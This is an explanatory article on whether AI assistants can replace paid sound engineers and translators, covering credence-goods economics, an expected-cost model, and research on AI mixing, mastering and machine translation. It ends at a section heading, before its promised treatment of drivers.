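# Can AI Assistants Replace Paid Experts? Sound Engineers, Translators and Drivers

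## The claim and what a paid expert provides

AI assistants are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for the person asking. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, made by the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are general-purpose assistants because they take requests on any subject. Specialised systems do one job, such as giving a song its final polish before release or driving a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver on board. AI companies and many commentators say that these products now give everybody help that only well-off people could once pay for.

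Sound engineering, written translation, live interpreting and driving are useful trades for testing that claim. People have long paid for all four, and in each the client's goal is easy to name (a finished track, a translated document, a conversation that both sides followed, arrival at a destination). Mistakes can cause anything from brief embarrassment to death.

### Who makes the claim

OpenAI published Fidji Simo's *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (2025) a few weeks before Simo joined the company as chief executive of Applications. Simo wrote that wealthy people have always "bought back their time" by hiring assistants, tutors, chefs and household staff, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work and errands. Simo argued that an AI agent, meaning an assistant that acts on the user's behalf, could give anyone some of those hours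 back. Simo cited Instacart, a grocery delivery company Simo had led, as a precedent. In 2012 paying someone else to do the shopping felt like a luxury for the very rich, but by 2025 Instacart's customers mirrored the US population.

Instacart is only a loose precedent, because it made a human service cheap by organising people better, and a person still does the shopping. Simo proposed that an agent could research decisions, plan vacations and schedule a tutor, but someone else would still do the tutoring. During a long illness, Simo had hired a tutor from Stanford to teach biology and genetics, an expense that Simo said AI would spare other patients. Simo also said that AI could explain lab results and offer second opinions, but that it "won't replace doctors".

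In a September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that each of us would have "a personal AI team, full of virtual experts in different areas". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* repeated the forecast but cautioned that the tools might not reach everyone, because AI companies were still working out how to make money from them. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI pointed to a free, ad-funded version of ChatGPT. It also described a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI can do and what people get out of it, and reported that the typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as the typical user.

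In a CNN interview of July 2025, which Dailymotion carries with a transcript, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates recalled the advantage of having very smart people to call when physics confused him. Now he puts the question to deep research, a mode in which an assistant gathers many sources and writes them up, then sends the result to those same friends and asks whether the AI got it right. Mostly they reply, "you didn't need me". But the friends still did some work by checking the answer, and someone without such friends would have had the same answer and no good way of knowing that it was right.

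Gates's optimism has cooled since he first made the general prediction. In 2023 he wrote that agents would "democratize services that today are too expensive for most people", as quoted in Audacy's *Bill Gates says every human will soon have a robot who works*. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected individuals to have to pay for most agents, though competition would make them very inexpensive. In August 2026 he was still joking to the technology news site GeekWire that he used to email "Claude-like people", who were slow and did not know every topic. But in the essay he published that month, he wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", depending on what people do now, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

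The version of the claim that names sound engineers, translators and drivers is common and has no particular author. It is even looser than Simo's because it leaves out which part of the expert's work the AI has taken over.

### The four parts of a paid service

A client who hires a translator for a contract buys advice, execution, checking and accountability. Advice covers what the client should do, such as whether to get a certified translation or which language version should prevail if the two differ. Execution is doing the work and delivering it. Checking is finding errors before they matter, for example by comparing every figure and name with the original. Accountability means that the client, a court or a regulator can make an identifiable party correct a mistake, pay for it or give up a licence over it.

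The mix of advice and execution varies by trade. A taxi passenger wants almost entirely execution, while a band may pay an engineer mainly for an opinion about what the song needs. Gates's physics questions called only for advice, which is one reason his experience does not apply to a taxi ride.

A machine can take over a task while accountability for the result stays where it was. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) set out a theory of that split for organisations that use and sell AI services. The split depends on the cost of checking whether an output is correct and fit to use, and on how easily responsibility can pass to another party by contract or professional rule. Where checking costs little and responsibility moves easily, the AI's work becomes a component that anyone can plug in. Where either condition fails, the organisation that must answer for the result keeps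 control of evidence, review and sign-off. In some services, a machine handles the routine parts while the organisation keeps the parts it must answer for. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with cases such as audit and legal services but have not measured anything, so it is only a guide to where to look for this split.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small firms in Kenya and Nigeria, found that participants checked AI output before using or sharing it, especially when someone outside the firm would hold them accountable for it. One chief executive accepted AI drafts on the condition that "someone has to check factual". A legal partner refused to rely on AI for current law without a way to verify that it was up to date. AI sped up drafting in these firms, but the people using it still had to check the output and answer for it.

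That arrangement could change. *Going Headless* (2026) argues that accountability can shift once outputs are standardized, verification is statistical, regulators accept new forms of control and customers accept a different division of responsibility. Robo-advisers, which manage investments by algorithm, have made part of this shift, but they still owe their clients the legal duties of a registered investment adviser.

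### Why clients often cannot judge the work

Checking matters more because clients often cannot tell whether the work was good, even after they have paid. Economists call such services credence goods, a category that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them as goods and services where the expert knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs. For example, someone whose car runs again after a repair knows the fault is gone but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. The seller can exploit this by doing too little work (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment) or billing for work nobody did (overcharging).

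Some sellers take advantage of customers who know less than they do. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews the field studies. In one, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11% asked for more than the distance justified. In another, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The human experts to whom people compare AI are therefore not always honest and competent.

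The theory relies mainly on two protections. Liability obliges the seller to solve the customer's problem, and verifiability lets the customer see which service the seller provided. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that either is enough to keep sellers honest, provided that customers are alike and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis. Translation fits this theory awkwardly, because a client who reads no Japanese can confirm that a Japanese document arrived but can check very little else. The main worry is the translator's skill and care rather than fraud, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave skill and care out of their model because those problems occur in other markets too.

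An assistant sold by flat subscription earns its maker nothing extra by recommending a bigger job, which largely removes the motive for overtreatment and overcharging, though advertising could bring a version of them back. Undertreatment remains a problem because a customer can't tell from reading a fluent translation whether it has left out a clause.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put language models, the kind of AI behind general-purpose assistants, into an experimental market for expert services. Four experts competed for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and earned 10 if an expert solved it, while a customer who stayed out of the market kept 1.6. A treatment that solved either problem cost the expert 6, and one that solved only the small problem cost 2. When experts were not liable, AI customers and AI experts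 completed no transactions, and human customers generally approached AI experts less often than human ones. Between humans, liability made the market more efficient, but verifiability did not.

The market also ran very efficiently, with no other rule in force, when human experts could delegate to a model and customers could see what goal the expert had given it. Unlike a subscription chatbot, the models in these experiments set their own prices and could profit from cheating. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether ChatGPT would swindle anyone, but better evidence of what makes people willing to rely on an expert they cannot judge.

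### Substitution, complement and new use

Whether AI takes work away from an expert depends on what the buyer would have done without it. AI is a substitute when a buyer uses it for something they would otherwise have paid a person to do. It is a complement when it makes a person's work more valuable or more in demand, for example by letting an interpreter prepare the vocabulary of an unfamiliar field overnight. A use is new when AI helps someone who would not have hired anyone.

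The claim that everyone can now have what the rich had is mostly about people who previously had no expert. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman said that in much of the developing world the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is "nothing at all" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*). Gates told GeekWire much the same about the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce. Simo describes AI coaching as filling a gap for people who have no coach.

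So we can learn little about how many translators have lost a client by counting the people who use AI for translation. When people would otherwise have gone without a translation, a lower-quality one can still help them. But it can also be bad enough to do harm, since someone who signs a badly translated contract can end up worse off than someone who didn't sign because they couldn't read it.

### The full cost

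The price on the invoice leaves out much of what a client pays. A fuller sum looks like this:

full cost = price + own time and checking + (chance of a serious error × loss × share of the loss not recovered)

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A translator charges 100, makes a serious error 1% of the time, and is insured, so the client recovers 80% of any loss. A chatbot is free but takes time worth 2, makes a serious error 5% of the time, and the client recovers nothing.

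| Document | Loss if the translation is badly wrong | Full cost, translator | Full cost, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 20 | about 100 | 3 |
| Contract | 10,000 | 120 | 502 |

For the contract, the translator's expected cost is 120, which is the fee of 100 plus a 1% chance of a serious error times the 20% of the 10,000 loss that the client cannot recover. The chatbot's expected cost is 502, which is its price of 2 plus a 5% chance of losing the full 10,000. The two cost the same when the loss at stake is about 2,040. Below that, the chatbot is cheaper, even though it makes five times as many serious errors.

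In this calculation, greater accuracy and greater accountability can lower the expected cost equally. If the chatbot's error rate fell from 5% to 1% and the client still recovered nothing, the contract's expected cost would be 102, and the chatbot would be cheaper than the translator for any document with less than 12,250 at stake. The figures would be the same if the error rate stayed at 5% but the chatbot's maker repaid 80% of losses. If the maker repaid nothing, the chatbot would need an error rate of 0.2% or less, a fifth of the translator's, to be cheaper however much was at stake. How much a client recovers in practice depends on contracts, courts and insurers.

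The cost of time and checking may be the hardest to reduce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result does not, because verification takes human time and experience. They argue that people first adopted AI widely for work they could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They warn against using a second AI to do the checking, since models share blind spots. The client with the Japanese contract cannot check the translation at all without paying somebody who reads Japanese.

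Clients seldom know the error rates in the formula, which is the credence problem again. The formula also uses average losses, so it can give the same result for a company that can absorb a loss of 10,000 and a family that cannot, even though the chatbot is a riskier purchase for the family. Finally, it counts only costs and leaves out what the work is worth to the client. If a translated menu is worth 30 to a restaurant owner, the owner will not hire a translator for 100 but will gain 27 by using a chatbot for 3, and no translator loses work.

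To judge whether AI can replace the person paid to master a song, translate a letter, interpret for half an hour at a clinic or drive someone home, we need to know which parts of the service AI supplies, how well it supplies them, what the full cost is, and who is accountable for its mistakes.

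## Sound engineering: advice, mixing and mastering

Clients can judge a sound engineer's work more easily than they can judge work in the other trades covered here, because a band can listen to its own song. Working out why the song sounds wrong and what to change is harder.

### What a studio engineer does

A song usually goes through recording, mixing and mastering. In recording, the engineer chooses a room, picks and places a microphone, and sets the level so that quiet passages stay above the background noise and loud ones do not distort. Recording mistakes are the hardest to repair, because no later step fully removes distortion or a bare room's echo from a voice.

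Mixing combines separate recordings, or tracks, into a song. *Agentic Music Post-Production* (Koo, Koo and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from Sony, lists the usual tools. Gain sets volume, and panning places a sound to the left or right. Equalisation, or EQ, changes the balance of low and high frequencies. Compression narrows the gap between loud and quiet moments, and reverb adds a sense of space. Engineers commonly work from single tracks to groups, such as all the drums, and then to the full mix. The settings interact, so turning up the drums, for example, can make the singer harder to hear.

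Mixing has no single right answer. *MixJudge* (Ho, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers who start from the same recordings produce substantially different results. Clients often use a rough mix or an existing song to show an engineer what they want.

Mastering prepares the finished mix for release. The mastering engineer adjusts the song's overall tone and loudness so that it fits alongside other releases, then makes the final files. The engineer is often the first person to listen to the song critically who did not already work on it.

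Nobody needs a licence to mix a record, so accountability in this trade is informal. If a client is disappointed with a mix, the engineer usually revises it, and engineers who keep disappointing clients stop getting work.

### A muddy vocal

Suppose a singer records a song in a bedroom and tells a chatbot that the vocal sounds muddy. "Muddy" usually means that the voice has too much energy in the low-mid frequencies, very roughly 200 to 500 hertz, which blurs the words. To train an AI system, Ho and colleagues make vocals muddy on purpose by boosting the low-mid frequencies and then restoring the original loudness.

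The description alone is enough to make two standard suggestions. The singer could stand further from the microphone, because most vocal microphones exaggerate bass at close range. The singer could also cut the low-mids by a few decibels with an equaliser. A general-purpose assistant can offer both suggestions in seconds, explain what a decibel is and say where to find the equaliser in common recording software. This is a new and helpful use of AI for many home singers.

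But the same complaint can have quite different causes:

| Possible cause | How the singer could check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth too close to the microphone | Record one line at 5, 15 and 30 centimetres | Sing from further away |
| Small, bare room that reinforces some low notes | Record the line in another room, or with thick bedding hung nearby | Move, or soften the room |
| Guitar or keyboard in the same frequency range | Mute the other tracks | Cut those frequencies in the instrument |
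| Too much added reverb | Switch the reverb off | Use less of it |
| Speakers or headphones that exaggerate bass | Play a familiar commercial song on them | Leave the vocal alone |

Any of these causes could lead a singer to write "my vocal sounds muddy." If the guitar is the cause and the singer cuts the low-mids of the voice, the voice becomes thin and the song stays muddy. A chatbot can still help by suggesting checks, but the singer has to do them and judge the results by ear. An engineer in the room would listen, move the microphone and listen again.

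People also mean different things by the same words. Stylianou, Francombe and colleagues (2026), in *One Prompt, Many Sounds*, asked 11 people, not necessarily audio experts, to adjust the balance of bass, midrange and treble in music, films and audiobooks to match each of 120 written requests. The listeners nearly agreed on some requests and differed widely on others, with a measure of spread that ranged from about 2 to about 251. They were adjusting playback, which is simpler than mixing. Even so, a chatbot that answers "make it warmer" with a single setting is guessing which of several sounds the person has in mind.

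### Whether uploading the audio helps

Some assistants now accept recordings, so a singer can upload a vocal instead of describing it. That helps only if the model can detect what is wrong with the recording, and tests of this ability give very uneven results.

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on twelve basic properties of sound, including loudness, reverberation and brightness (roughly, how much high-frequency energy a sound has). Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Three people who answered a tenth of the questions averaged 91%. The best model, Qwen3-Omni from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 72%, and about half the systems scored close to 50%. On reverberation, which can make a vocal sound muddy, the people made no mistakes and Qwen3-Omni scored 68%.

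Sun and colleagues also looked for where the models failed by training small classifiers on the output of eight models' audio encoders, the components that turn sound into numbers. Every classifier scored at least 60% overall, while most of the complete models scored around 50%. The encoders in those models had captured useful information that the rest of the model failed to use.

Newer models did better on a different test. In *MRMAD*, a study by the audio company Bose and two American universities, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) played models a clean clip and then a damaged copy, and asked which of four faults the copy had. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 86% of the time, against 61% for the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash and 28% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5. Guessing would score 25%. On a sample of 168 questions covering all the tasks, three audio professionals named the fault 99% of the time and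 three ordinary listeners 81%. Depending on the model, a singer who uploads a track could therefore get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary listener's or one close to a guess.

Judging the severity of a fault was harder. When asked to put three damaged clips in order of severity, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71% right on the sample that human listeners also judged, while ordinary listeners got 88% and professionals 99%. Home recordings are also messier than these clips. In the fault-naming task, Li and colleagues applied one strong fault at a time and supplied the clean original for comparison, whereas a home recording may have several mild faults at once and no clean original.

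Ho and colleagues came closest to testing the muddy vocal itself. They created 11 vocal problems, ten of which form opposite pairs such as muddy and thin, and tested whether a model could tell which of two versions of a clip had which fault. An answer counted only if the model got both halves of the pair right, which happens 25% of the time by chance. Three openly available audio models scored 25%, 24% and 37%. MixJudge, a specialised system that they trained on such faults, scored 84%, but it had two advantages. It received the voice and the backing separately, while the others received only the blend, and it was tested on the same kinds of faults that it had trained on.

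In another test, MixJudge chose among 31 treatments, including no change, for each of 88 unprocessed vocal clips. Its choice was closer than the untreated clip to a professional engineer's version in 73% of cases, compared with 38% for a random choice. Closeness was measured by loudness and frequency balance, which are only part of what makes a vocal good.

### Advice on mixing

The most direct comparison of AI and expert advice comes from Clemens and Marasović (2025), in *MixAssist*. They recorded seven sessions, involving 12 producers in all, in which an amateur mixed a song with an experienced producer as mentor. They extracted 431 pieces of expert advice, linked them to the music under discussion, and used some of them to train existing audio models further. They then asked ten music producers to compare replies from the best of these models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio, with what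 the human mentors had said.

In 100 comparisons, the producers preferred the AI's reply 40 times and the mentor's 33 times. They rated both good 12 times and both bad 15 times. Leaving out the ties, chance would produce a gap that large about half the time, so the result is best treated as a draw. The format also favoured the AI. The mentors' replies were transcribed from live sessions, where a mentor can be brief because both people are listening to the same thing. The AI did well when it gave a fuller explanation, for instance of compression to a confused amateur. The mentors did better when they had to work out what an amateur meant by a remark as short as "0.5".

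Clemens and Marasović then had ten producers use the assistant for about five minutes while mixing a track of their own choice. Seven found the conversation at least somewhat natural, and seven said its suggestions included at least a little they had not considered. They complained mainly about its grasp of the music, and one said it would have been "more helpful had it been able to analyze the audio". The producers in the original sessions mostly wanted a teacher that would explain why a track needs a compressor and how to set one. Some feared that advice based on industry standards would make everybody's music sound the same.

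With good advice, the singer still has to find the right setting. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Audio Effects Parameters from Natural Language?*, Doh, Koo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find it. Given a word such as "warm" or "bright", a model had to produce 18 numbers for an equaliser or 25 for a reverb. The researchers applied these settings to recordings of drums, guitar and piano. They scored the results by their distance from recordings processed with settings that people had chosen for the same word, so lower scores are better.

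For equalisation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.22 (lower is better), while random settings scored 0.53 and two halves of the human data differed by 0.09. For reverb, it scored 0.70, barely better than the 0.75 of random settings. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, scored 0.45 on reverb unaided and 0.28 when given five human examples. When Doh and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a numerical summary of the input sound, its equaliser settings improved slightly and its reverb settings got worse.

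No listener judged any of these results, and the equaliser test covered only seven words, none of which was "muddy". *FxSearcher* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports less favourable results for the same technique, with mean opinion scores of 1.77 on speech and 2.70 on instrumental music, on a scale that conventionally runs from 1 to 5. Those figures also deserve some caution, because competitors have an incentive to choose tests that suit their own method.

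Koo and colleagues measured how much is lost when an AI turns mixing advice into settings. They corrected automatically planned mixes in several ways and measured how far each result was from the professional mix. The distance was 2.17 without corrections and 0.90 with the best numerical settings for the same effects, which required access to the professional mix. They then gave the AI verbal advice that also drew on the professional mix and left it to choose the numbers. The distance fell only to 1.87 when the advice described the sound and to 1.78 when it named the tools to adjust, which is a quarter to a third of the available improvement. A human singer could do better than the AI by turning the knob and listening, but that takes time and a trained ear, which a client pays an engineer to supply.

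Models did not reliably improve their mixes by listening to them and trying again. Koo and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o-audio each mix clips from two collections of songs, then revise the mixes over three rounds. Revision moved the mixes further from the professional mix in four of the six cases, and in five of the six when the models wrote a critique before each revision. GPT-4o-audio dates from 2024 and Flash is Google's lighter line of models, so stronger assistants may do better.

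### Automated mixing and mastering

Specialised systems process the audio themselves instead of giving advice. In mastering, the best-known products are LANDR, an online service, and Ozone, a program from iZotope. With LANDR, a musician uploads a finished mix, and software analyses it, applies equalisation, compression and a limiter (which caps the peaks so that the whole track can play louder), and returns a master. Ozone's assistant also analyses the track, but it proposes settings that the user can change in their own software. Both work from a finished mix, so neither can move a microphone, and neither can turn down a guitar that is covering the voice, as an engineer with the separate tracks could.

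Research systems now attempt the harder job of mixing from separate tracks. MixAgent, built by Koo and colleagues, sorts the tracks into groups, then chooses effects for each track, each group and the full mix, using plans from similar songs as a guide. It sets those effects with the help of a reference song that the user supplies. One component flags tracks that need correction and another proposes new settings, working up from single tracks. An engineer can see, change or undo every setting. About two thirds of MixAgent's corrections brought the mix closer to the professional version, compared with roughly half or fewer for a model without the special training.

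Eleven people then rated mixes of ten clips from 0 to 100, including the original human mixes. They scored MixAgent's mixes clearly above those of Qwen3-Omni, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o-audio, whose scores did not differ significantly from one another. They scored the human mixes well above all the AI mixes. MixAgent had only a small part of a professional's toolkit and could not change its choice of effects once it had made a plan.

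Another specialised mixer, MEGAMI, came much closer to human work. In *Automatic Music Mixing using a Generative Model of Effect Embeddings* (2025), twelve volunteers, half with production experience, compared mixes of seven songs in isolated listening booths. They rated MEGAMI's mixes nearly as good as the human ones overall, and clearly better on some songs, including the grunge and Britpop examples. The two studies used different songs, listeners and rules, so their results do not conflict. MixAgent had to choose ordinary studio effects and imitate the style of a reference song, whereas MEGAMI processes the audio with a neural network, which leaves an engineer no familiar settings to adjust afterwards.

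Beating one human mix is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because engineers mix the same song differently and a listener who dislikes the human version may just dislike that engineer's taste. *Automatic music mixing with deep learning and out-of-domain data* (2022) describes a listening test intended only for professional mixing engineers, who rated mixes of six songs for production value, clarity and excitement. The human mixes received lower ratings on the jazz and dance-pop songs. The paper also notes that experienced judges tend not to rate any mix as very good, which narrows the gap between human and machine scores.

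Some tests don't compare automatic processing with an engineer's work. In *Automatic Equalization for Individual Instrument Tracks Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), 26 listeners preferred automatically equalised tracks to the originals by nearly two to one, and were undecided 14% of the time. All 26 worked at the organisation that developed the system. The result suggests that automatic EQ is better than leaving a track as it is, which is the relevant comparison for a home singer with no engineer but of little use to a studio client.

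The mastering research has a similar gap:

- In *Differentiable Signal Processing With Black-Box Audio Effects* (2021), 17 musicians, sound engineers and other practised listeners rated an experimental system about level with an existing automated one, using clips four seconds long.
- In *ITO-Master* (2025), ten people with two to five years' experience judged how closely automatic masters matched the style of a reference song. They preferred the new system to older ones, but their scores ran all the way from 0 to 100, and the test included no master by an engineer.
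- *SonicMaster* (2025) describes a system that follows written requests such as "Make this audio brighter". Its listeners compared each clip only with the version before processing.

These studies suggest that automated mastering improves an unmastered track, but they are weak evidence that it can replace a good mastering engineer. Four-second clips are also a poor test of a job that includes making a whole album sound cohesive.

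### Prices and engineers' work

LANDR sells mastering by subscription or by the track, and Ozone is software that a musician can use on any number of songs. Mastering engineers normally charge per song, so automation saves the most money for people who release a lot of music. It is also low-risk for a home demo, since a musician who dislikes the master can try again. For a record label marketing a single, the engineer's fee is a small part of the total spending.

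The cost of making an album was falling long before chatbots. In Berklee Today's *Artistry in the Algorithms*, Jonathan Bailey, a former chief technology officer of iZotope, said that an album once cost $1 million to make, then $10,000 and now $1,000, and called generative AI "just a point on that curve". His figures are round, cover the whole album rather than the engineer's share, and come from someone who had worked for a seller of such tools. Still, they suggest that many people who use AI on their recordings today had already stopped paying for a studio, or had never paid for one.

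Working engineers can use a general-purpose assistant without handing it their job. In Windows Central's *A London musician recorded with Muse and Phil Collins, now he's co-producing*, David Domminney Fowler, a guitarist who has worked as a producer and engineer since he was 19, described using an early version of ChatGPT. When asking it directly for melodies gave poor results, he wrote small programs that add chords, drums and bass lines to a MIDI file, which stores notes rather than sound. He pasted the programs into ChatGPT, and it wrote code that used them to produce new music.

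ChatGPT sometimes wrote 14 bars instead of 16, which Fowler fixed by telling it to keep a tally. He used it for composition and code, and did not describe asking it how to mix. He also hoped to use GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, as an assistant engineer. ChatGPT complemented his own work, and he could use it this way only because he could program. This is one enthusiastic musician's account from the early days of ChatGPT, so we can't infer from it how engineers in general work now.

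There is little evidence that AI has taken sound engineers' jobs, but official statistics are poorly suited to detecting such losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts sound engineering technicians as a single occupation, which covers concerts, theatre, film and broadcasting as well as music studios. Automated mastering has no obvious effect on concert sound. The bureau's main survey of jobs and wages also leaves out the self-employed, and freelance mixing and mastering engineers are among the people most exposed to a cheap online substitute. Their income could fall sharply without changing the official headcount or average wage.

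A rise in the total would be just as hard to interpret, because other work, such as freelance video, also needs sound engineers. To trace a loss to AI, researchers would need to follow independent engineers' fees and bookings over time. They would need to compare tasks that software now does cheaply, such as mastering a single, with tasks it does not, such as recording a drummer. They would also have to separate the effect of AI from the much older fall in recording costs that Bailey described.

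## Written translation

Unlike a band, which can hear whether its own song sounds right, a company that orders a contract in Czech often has nobody who can read the translation to check it. Translators have competed with machines for much longer than sound engineers. Babel Fish, a free online translator, appeared in 1997 and Google Translate in 2006. Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010 and began moving it to neural networks, the technology behind today's assistants, in 2016. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many translators already earned part of their income by correcting machine translations.

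### One television episode, three methods

Suppose a streaming company wants Czech subtitles for a 45-minute television episode. It sends the English script to an agency, which finds a freelance translator, delivers the finished file and must fix any problems the client complains about.

A translator who works from scratch watches the episode and decides, line by line, what each character means and how a Czech speaker would say it. When two colleagues call each other "you" in English, the translator must choose between the formal and the informal word in Czech. A joke may need replacing, and the new one has to be short enough to read before it leaves the screen. Because the translator must understand each line to write it, they do much of the checking while drafting.

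In post-editing, the agency runs the script through a translation system and pays the freelancer a lower rate to correct the result, which it expects to take much less time. In *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a June 2026 Financial Times newsletter, the subtitler Petr Čermoch described a big agency that cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. At those rates, the fee for the 45-minute episode drops from $225 to $67.50, and the translator would have to finish in less than a third of the time to earn the same per hour. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts told the newspaper that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

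These are only two people's accounts, but an older estimate is consistent with them. In *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (Understanding AI, 2023), the market analyst Arle Lommel estimated that clients paid about 60% as much for post-editing as for conventional translation.

Some companies now skip the correction as well, and the agency delivers the machine's subtitles unchanged. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to work this way because the raw output increasingly satisfies them. The client may still be able to hold the agency to its contract, but nobody has compared the Czech with the English. Slator's *Google Automatic AI Translations Search* described in 2025 how Google automatically translates English web pages for people who search in other languages. The site's owner did not order these translations and may never see them.

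### Why translators find post-editing harder

Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that post-editing machine translations is "two or three times harder than pure translation work", for half the pay. To check a machine translation thoroughly, Rawson has to read it alongside the original and question both. A post-editor has to judge whether the two texts match before deciding whether anything needs rewriting, while someone translating from scratch reads only the original and writes down what it means.

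Better machine translation makes checking only a little easier. The translator has fewer mistakes to fix but still has to read everything to find them, and the remaining ones are hard to notice because the sentences are fluent. If the system drops a "not", the Czech sentence still reads well. The translator is also under pressure to work faster because the rate is lower, though the agency still expects a clean text.

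Alon Lavie, an executive at Unbabel, which sells machine translation, told Understanding AI in 2023 that editing machine output was faster and more cost-effective for most types of content. Several translators told the same newsletter that fixing the output took longer than starting afresh. They may have had different standards in mind. A machine translation can be quick to edit into something usable, but making it as good as the translator's own work can take longer than translating from scratch.

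*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) attributes translators' discontent less to the technology than to how agencies introduce it. It describes agencies that impose poorly paid post-editing on translators, on restrictive platforms that also collect data for further automation. According to the Financial Times, many experienced translators now refuse post-editing work, and less skilled and experienced people are replacing them.

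Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, found a similar mood among members of Quebec's professional association for translators in late 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI tools, 29% were thinking of it and 18% were undecided. Only 48 respondents could supervise student placements, and nearly half of them had become less willing or unwilling to do so. However, only 18% of the members opened the survey, and almost half of those who stated their experience had worked for more than 20 years, so some may have been close to retirement anyway.

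### How good machine translation is

The best public test is an annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which people judge translations of texts that the systems have not seen. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers output from 60 systems. Professional annotators judged 15 language pairs, in most cases by marking the errors in each text and giving it a score. They also judged human translations commissioned by the organisers, which finished in the top group, where the scores are too close to separate, in only six of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14.

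Human translators lost their lead only recently. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) re-examined earlier WMT results that experts had annotated in detail. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three, placing second at best, from Japanese into Chinese, and eighth of 15 from English into Spanish. The annotators also found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair, though many of the errors were minor.

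*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translation systems from 2024 were more accurate than the human translator, but that the human was clearly more fluent. Overall, the human translation and the best two systems were too close to separate. The accuracy scores are averages, however, and for a client with a contract, one serious mistake is worse than a dozen small ones.

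Results also vary by language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, took the translation of each paragraph that people had rated highest in the 2025 test and averaged the scores, which run from 0 to 100:

| Translation | Average score of the best-rated version |
|---|---|
| English into Simplified Chinese | 98.9 |
| Czech into German | 98.7 |
| English into Japanese | 98.4 |
| English into Ukrainian | 95.6 |
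| English into Russian | 95.1 |
| English into Estonian | 88.9 |
| English into Icelandic | 83.4 |

Estonian and Icelandic have few speakers, so there is much less text in them for training AI. Different judges scored each language, so small differences between the languages' scores mean little. The scores are also higher than any client could count on, because they are based on the best of many attempts at each paragraph, and a client with one chatbot gets one attempt.

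Speech was the hardest type of text in the 2025 test, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. Literary texts were the easiest, but this is weak evidence about translating novels, because the English text was the first two chapters of an amateur story from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own and the Japanese texts were two short stories from 1938 and 1942. Kocmi and colleagues chose material that judges without specialist knowledge could assess, so the test shows little about how well the systems translate contracts or drug leaflets. They found that leading systems still struggled with non-standard writing, specialist terminology and grammatical gender in some languages.

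In the 2026 test, systems also had to follow instructions, such as using a formal tone or keeping to a glossary, and ignoring an instruction counted as an error (WMT, 2026). The organisers encouraged human translators to post-edit machine output, and for many language pairs they ordered no human translation. For those pairs, the test can rank systems against one another but not against human translators.

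*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports early results from an AI judge that ranked competing translations. Translations that people produced by post-editing came first or second in all six language pairs where they appeared, with an average position of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, below the strongest AI systems. The developers caution that an AI judge may simply prefer wording close to a machine's, and that only human judges can settle the matter. If human judges agree with the ranking, post-editing produces the best translations, even though agencies have been cutting pay for it and some are now dropping it.

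Automatic quality checks can miss that a translation is in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues had seven AI models translate 3,277 documents, then used quality scores from software to choose the best version of each. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen versions as being in the wrong language. Nine of those were correct Indonesian that the detector had misidentified as Malay, but most of the rest were real failures. Of 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, 54 came out in another language, 51 of them in Russian. The quality scores had favored fluent text regardless of its language.

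Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed all 154 cases, so this fault is easy to fix once somebody knows to look for it, but a client who reads neither Kazakh nor Russian might never notice it. Automatic scores were also misleading for translations in the right language. In the 2025 test, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it well below the leaders.

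### Where clients still pay a person

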